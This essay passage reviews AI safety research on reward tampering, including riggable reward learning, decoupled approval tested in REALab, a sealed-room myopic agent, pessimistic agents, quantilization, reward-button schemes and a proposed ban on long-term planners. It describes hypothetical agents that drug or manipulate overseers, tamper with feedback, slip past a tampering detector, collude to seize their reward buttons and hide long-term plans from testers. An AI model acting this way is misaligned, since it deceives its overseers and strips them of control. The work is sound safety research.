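With two corrupt places, five viewpoints are enough, because three true reports outnumber two false ones. A robot that suspects the rewards it gets in the shower are false could ask someone in the kitchen about showers. Stories can provide enough viewpoints because people can tell them almost anywhere about almost anything, and careful evaluations in the laboratory can too. Ordinary reward is enough only if there is no corruption. Watching people falls between ordinary reward and stories, because by watching someone in a room, the robot mostly learns about places she could soon reach from there.

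The drugged owner is a harder case than the shower. The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the robot is when it gets the report. But a drugged owner would give the same false report wherever the robot was, so five reports from her would be no better evidence than one. The robot would need reports from people it hadn't drugged, or a record of what the owner said before it drugged her.

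### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent can also steer its own learning without falsifying anything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, and becoming a doctor brings 1 if medicine is the goal. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother to get the larger reward. Either parent would answer honestly, but the child has chosen its goal, rather than learned it, by deciding which parent to ask.

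Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the goal it expects to end up with. An agent can have reason to rig the process even when doing so lowers its reward under every possible goal. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whether the child's goal turns out to be banking or medicine, the child still asks her, because it then gets 9 instead of 1.

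A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends only on facts about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is the agent's history and μ is a possible environment. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. If the parents always agree, the child's question is uninfluenceable, because either parent will reveal the same fact.

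An agent can exploit the process that sets its goal even if it can only influence that process, not rig it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can arrange to receive the opposite goal, so that it tries to make black win when it plays white, and white win when it plays black. Each color is still the intended winner half the time, so the program hasn't rigged the process. But it will now always be trying to make its own side lose, which is much easier.

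Armstrong and colleagues tried the career example on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on each side. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without asking, it counted each career as half its goal, so it went for the money and expected a reward of 4.9. By the parents' actual standard, it earned −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. A household robot might likewise avoid its owner whenever it expected her to ask it to mop the floor.

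Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under some fixed policy. They compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the function that somebody wrote an hour ago can't influence its goal. An agent told to maximise the function that will be there in an hour can choose its goal by writing the function itself. An agent told to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so. Likewise, if the robot drugged its owner, it would learn nothing about what she would have said if it had left her alone.

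This version depends heavily on preparation. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so an owner who wants to be able to change her mind has to give up some protection. Somebody also has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply to the world, which is the same difficulty as finding the kitchen in a learned model.

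### Asking about an action the agent did not take

All these designs need good probability estimates, which large neural networks don't reliably provide. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found a way to keep an agent from learning from forged feedback without requiring it to recognise the forgery. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor how good the other would be. Training then uses the answer to encourage or discourage only the action the agent asked about.

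Suppose the household robot is equally likely to wash up or to tamper with the feedback, and tampering adds 10 to any score its owner gives at that step. She gives washing up 1 and tampering 0. If she scores the action the robot takes, washing up gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so training favours tampering. If she instead scores an action drawn separately from the one the robot takes, the robot tampers half the time whichever action she scores, which adds 5 on average to both scores. Washing up then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so washing up leads by 1, as it would without tampering.

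The researchers tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. The world has no protected reward channel. It stores feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push them. The blocks stand in for any feedback that an agent can influence, such as ratings from a user whose digital assistant has got her hooked on games because that makes her easier to please.

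In the main task, the agent collects apples and can unlock a door to reach a larger one. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
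| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% probably shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Much of the improvement came from using approval at all. These agents seek only immediate approval, so they tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples but didn't go looking for one. In a version based on a different learning algorithm, the tampering rate fell from 26% to 12% when the researchers separated the question from the action.

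The detector had caught every case of tampering by a similar agent it hadn't been trained on. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being detected.

The mathematical guarantee requires tampering to raise the scores of all actions equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. For example, a drug might make the owner enthusiastic only about drugs. Suppose it adds 10 to her score for drugging and nothing to her score for washing up, which is 1. If the robot drugs her half the time, her scores for drugging average 5, so training favours the drug. If it drugs her only 1% of the time, they average 0.1, and training makes drugging rarer still. In this example, the method works as long as the robot initially drugs her less than 10% of the time, and Uesato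 and colleagues suspect that something similar may hold more widely.

The supervisor also has to be able to judge actions the robot hasn't taken and allow for their long-term consequences. In the experiments, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the method hasn't been tested with a supervisor who gets tired or confused.

### Means that look like ends

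Even a sober owner whose button works perfectly can mislead a robot about her goal. She may press the button when the robot buys washing-up liquid because she expects clean dishes to follow. If the robot takes the press to mean that she likes washing-up liquid, it will buy far more than she needs.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage this can do in a model with three states. In the household example, a dinner party is worth 20 to the owner, and the cleaning required the day before is worth −1. On all other days nothing happens, which is worth 0, but each of those days brings a 1% chance that the robot can get a party under way. The best policy takes every chance and earns an average of 19 per 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

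Suppose the robot wrongly values cleaning at +1. By its own measure, taking every chance of a party would bring it an average of 21 per 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, but it can get 1 a day by cleaning forever and never letting the party start. The owner then gets −1 every day, the lowest average possible in this model. The error is small compared with the value of a party, but parties are rare and the robot can clean every day.

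A common way of learning reward from people's choices produces this kind of error. A person chooses which of two short sequences of events she prefers, and the method treats her choice as a comparison of the rewards within them. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if she does this, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, the method learns the long-term value of each state instead of its reward. No number of comparisons would correct this. With longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of the two.

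Their theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state model, though they expect the problem to arise wherever the best things are rare and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. The evidence model again causes the problem, this time because it leaves out the owner's plans. A better model would allow that she may have pressed the button because of what she expected to happen next, which the robot would then have to work out.

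## Removing the conditions that make seizing the button pay

A robot can misread what its reward refers to and still leave the button alone if it has nothing to gain by seizing it. Several proposals are meant to remove the incentive even if the robot never learns whether its reward is about the kitchen or the button, for example by changing how far ahead it plans, how it handles doubt or how hard it tries to maximise its reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss most of these proposals in their 2022 paper and have concerns about each one they discuss.

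### An agent in a sealed room

An agent that counts only its next few rewards gains little from a takeover. But a short horizon alone doesn't protect the reward channel. With a prior of 1 in 11 for the proximal model, holding up a card already increases expected reward for an agent that counts 18 steps. The design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, therefore combines a short horizon with a locked door.

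The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and in each episode it maximises only that episode's reward. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the agent then receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

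Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns 0.6 units of reward at each. If it persuaded the operator to leave after step 40 and run an errand for it, it would lose the 36 units from the remaining 60 steps. It would gain nothing, because the errand would come too late to affect any reward it cares about. So even if the agent knows exactly how to take over the world, it has no incentive to use that knowledge.

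The agent can still try to influence the operator while the door is shut. If he asks for the solution to a problem, a convincing answer gets as much reward as a correct one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter don't consider this dangerous, since people who discover a faulty answer can change the procedure and try again. They suggest asking the agent in the next episode for the best case against its own proposal. This seems a little optimistic if a faulty answer, such as a bad bridge design, could do harm before anyone discovers the fault. The agent could also threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward, but it would need the operator to carry out the threat, and he could refuse once he left.

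The main drawback is the agent's isolation. Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024 that people could build such an agent, but it would be inconvenient for work that needs constant contact with the economy. It could, for example, advise the household robot's owner on cleaning her kitchen but not do the cleaning itself.

Training might also fail to produce the short horizon the designers intended. *Non-myopia stories* lists six ways this could happen. For example, a model that simulates people could take on their long-term goals, and training over many episodes could favour agents that look beyond the current episode.

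### Making the wrong models expensive

The sealed room leaves one loophole. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer, not the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick him into starting something that would alter the stored number after he left. As with the box and the camera, nothing in the agent's record rules out that supposition.

The designers respond by giving models of this kind a very low prior. Each world-model has limited memory for predicting what happens during an episode and unlimited memory for computing what happens between episodes. Its prior shrinks by a constant factor for each extra memory cell it uses during the episode. A model in which reward depends only on the room can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A model in which reward depends on the operator's errand has to compute the errand's effects before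 it can predict the reward, which should take more memory. If the factor is 1/100 and the errand takes ten extra cells, that model starts out 10²⁰ times less probable.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that a severe enough penalty can bring the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models as close to 1 as the designers want. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of this kind needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, they note that the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks used more memory in larger environments, but this does not establish that the assumption holds for errands and stored rewards.

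The penalty also applies to models the designers want the agent to have. A good model of the operator that needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one would start at a disadvantage of 10²⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Even if it made each observation ten times as probable as the crude model did, it would need 2,000 observations to catch up. The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent will become safe. The designers expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they admit this part of the argument is informal.

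A robot that works in a real kitchen would need another source of bias. One option is the cancel buttons and other exceptions that Cohen discussed on Hear This Idea, which make proximal models longer to describe. These exceptions might deter the robot from running a deliberate test, but as in the card example, a few accidents could outweigh even a strong bias.

The sealed agent is better protected against accidents because, as long as nobody alters the stored rewards, it gets no evidence for the model its designers want it to reject.

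### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can consider the proximal model quite probable and still leave the camera alone. It selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β that its designers choose. It then scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models and picks the plan with the highest score.

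With a larger β, the agent considers more models, including improbable ones. Suppose it has only two, a box model in which reward is the number on the box and a camera model in which reward is what the camera sees, and the odds are 10 to 1 for the box model. As long as the agent considers the box model, holding up the card looks like a wasted step, so it keeps working. It holds up the card only if it considers the camera model alone.

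| The agent's experience | Probability of the box model | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has ever blocked the camera | 91% | Works | Works | Works |
| One accident, after which reward followed the camera | 9% | Holds up the card | Works | Works |
| Two such accidents | 0.1% | Holds up the card | Holds up the card | Works |

Pessimism therefore removes the motive for experimenting, but a moderately pessimistic agent can still learn from accidents. A more general theorem by Cohen and Hutter offers stronger protection. It applies to any event that has never happened, such as the agent covering the camera itself. The agent's models include a copy of the true model, identical except that reward stops forever once this event happens. The two models make the same predictions until then, so no observation before the event can lower the copy's probability relative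 to the original's. Earlier accidents with the camera don't refute the copy either, because the agent didn't cause them. If β is high enough to include the copy, the worst case for covering the camera is a reward of 0 from then on, so the agent chooses another action or asks a human mentor to choose.

β may have to be extremely close to 1. The probability that the agent ever causes the event is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior of the true model and c is the copy's prior as a fraction of w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, β must be within one hundred-billionth of 1 to keep this bound below 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the designers could in effect raise w by first letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while.

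The protection also applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic household robot would avoid a new dishwasher for the same reason it avoids covering its camera, unless its mentor used the dishwasher first. It could still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. In general, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often.

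Cohen and Hutter say their argument about wireheading is informal, and their ideal agent would need far too much computation to build. When asked on the podcast Hear This Idea what problem he was stuck on, Cohen said he had been trying to make pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice, but something wasn't working.

Simpler forms of pessimism are easier to apply. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. That answer may be one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers, and proves that this improves the choice in a simplified mathematical model, which it doesn't present as realistic.

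### Not trying for the maximum

An imitator predicts what a person would do in its place and does that, rather than choosing actions for their reward. If the owner's housekeeper would never press the button with a broom handle, a perfect imitation of the housekeeper wouldn't either, even if it knew the button controls a memory cell. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that stronger imitators would only resemble people more closely. They might think in ways no human can, but they would use this ability to predict human actions, so they would achieve little more than a human would.

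This also limits how useful imitators are, and developers may be tempted to retrain them to pursue a goal. Cohen thought it plausible that this retraining could bring out abilities that had stayed hidden during imitation. He called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" that got their strength from imitating text and had learned only a little from reward. Developers have since relied much more on reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that even a small error in the imitation could be unsafe. It suggests that an imitator should consider only the present step, so that it never imitates badly now to make its later predictions easier.

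Developers often train a model on reward but penalise it for moving too far from a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents. A good imitator is uncertain what a person would do in a strange situation, so it gives some probability to many actions that no person would take. A reward-seeking agent can bring about such situations and then take those actions with little penalty.

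Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed, uses reward only to narrow down the choice of plans. A quantilizer starts with a range of plans that a person might make, ranks them by expected reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose one in a million of the housekeeper's plans involves seizing the button. These plans have the highest expected reward, so they are all in the top 1%, and a quantilizer with q = 1% picks one of them with probability 1 in 10,000. In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the person to take any particular harmful action.

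A smaller q gives better ordinary plans but makes the robot less safe. At q = one in a million, the robot would always seize the button. The risk also grows with repetition. If the robot with q = 1% picks a new plan every day, it has about a 31% chance of seizing the button at least once in ten years.

Everitt and colleagues use the same idea against false rewards. Their agent explores, lists every place where the observed reward is at least δ, and settles in one of them at random. Suppose there are 40 such places, δ is 0.8 and at most two of the places give false rewards. The agent's true reward is then at least 0.8 × 38/40, or 0.76, on average. An agent that went to the place with the highest observed reward might get no true reward. The designers have to choose δ, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent could set it. The method also requires that many places have high observed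 rewards and that only a few of those rewards are false.

An agent could also maximise a quantity that grows more slowly than total reward, such as its square root, which would make it risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that people could pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. For the agent with 1,000 steps left, honest work would be worth √600, or about 24.5, and an immediate attempt to seize the button with a 70% chance of success would be worth 0.7 × √1,000, or about 22.1, so risk aversion would deter it at first. But if the agent works for 100 steps and its chance of success rises to 95%, the attempt is worth about 29.8, so risk aversion no longer deters it once it is likely to succeed.

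### Guarding a button the agent wants pressed

Physical protection keeps the button out of the agent's reach without changing the agent's motives. In 2025 Byrnes extended this idea by asking what would happen if developers deliberately trained an agent to want a button pressed. They would remove the agent's other drives and connect its reward to a button on a wall. Byrnes expects that a few presses would be enough to make the agent want the button pressed, just as a few doses of an addictive drug can make a person want more.

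The agent would then work to get the button pressed. Its owner could promise to press it if the agent wrote a working app, improved a solar cell or earned a billion dollars. She wouldn't need to understand how it made the money. She could hire lawyers and accountants to check, and wait a year before pressing the button so that the police or angry customers had time to expose any fraud. The agent would have to trust her promises, so she would need a record of keeping them.

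She could also ask the agent for a better way to make AI safe, hoping the button would keep it under control until she had one. Byrnes doubts this would work, because experts already disagree about which safety plans are sound, so the agent could earn a button press with a plan that convinces her but isn't sound. She could have two copies of the agent debate the plan and reward the winner, but both would gain more by working together to get control of their buttons.

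Byrnes calls the reward-button idea "a terrible plan" because it works only while the agent can't manipulate its owner, steal the button or send out a copy of itself to gather money and power. These all become easier as the agent becomes more capable, and an agent that can earn a billion dollars by itself may already be close to managing them. Once it could, it would probably want to get rid of people who might interfere with the button, or make them willing to press it. Byrnes also worries that the arrangement would be cruel if the agent is conscious, because it resembles getting someone addicted to a drug and then making them work for it.

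In one variation, the owner hides the button by pausing the agent after it sends an email, scoring the email and restarting the agent, so that the reward seems to come from sending a good email. Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to care about appearing to do well and not getting caught. Some readers were more hopeful about agents that want reward. One suggested that such agents might be easier to manage than agents with secret long-term goals, especially if they cared only about the current episode.

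Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggested a reward that is harder to forge than a button press. The agent would value cryptographic reward tokens, long secret numbers that people generate before switching the agent on. Guards would keep the tokens somewhere secure, hand them out while the agent cooperates and destroy them if it tries to seize them. A program can check such a number without containing it, and finding one by guessing is infeasible.

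The tokens are impractical to forge, but they don't protect the guards. Byrnes suggests splitting control so that, say, three of five people must agree before the agent gets a token, but he thinks even this would be only slightly better than a button on a wall. Suppose an agent can corrupt each person with probability 10%, independently of the others. Its chance of corrupting at least three of the five is then about 0.9%. If it can corrupt each with probability 90%, that chance rises to about 99%, which is higher than the 90% it would have if one person controlled the tokens. Byrnes also notes that Bostrom's plan assumes designers can give an AI a goal such as collecting tokens, which researchers now consider much harder than they once did. If the agent instead learns from reward, it could take its reward to be about the output of the program that checks the tokens, and tamper with that.

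### Forbidding agents that plan far ahead

None of these designs helps if developers build something else because it earns more. In 2024, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell therefore proposed a legal ban on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learner with a long time horizon.

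Cohen and colleagues favour a ban over a safety test because a test may be either dangerous or uninformative. Testers might have to give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control to learn whether it would take it, and an agent that recognised a fake opportunity would behave well in order to pass. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that testing with fake opportunities could work for years, and produce hundreds of papers, before failing on the first agent able to recognise them. He would relax the ban once researchers could show that the agents it covers were safe.

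Cohen admits that the ban would also stop some harmless agents. To limit this, he would exempt systems trained with too little computing power to be dangerous and systems that only imitate people. In 2024 he could say only roughly where the limit on computing power should be. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that computing power is an inadequate measure of the danger and proposes regulating agents by how many actions they take in a row on their own. That would be closer to Cohen's concern, though an agent can plan years ahead while taking only a few actions between human checks.

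Other critics call the ban politically unrealistic or the danger speculative. Cohen concedes that a full ban may not be feasible yet, and suggests export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests in the meantime. He complains that academics who dismiss the danger as speculation seldom say which step of the argument is wrong. The complaint is fair, but some of the steps are hard to check, including the claim that a takeover is possible. A lawmaker could reasonably want more evidence before banning a class of valuable products, but if the proposal is right about testing, that evidence may not arrive in time.

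The definition also depends on what an algorithm was designed to do. A developer who trains a model on short tasks hasn't designed a long-term planner, but might end up with one in any of the ways that *Non-myopia stories* describes. A regulator enforcing the ban would then have to find out how far ahead the model plans, and a model that is hiding a long-term plan has a strong incentive to look short-sighted.
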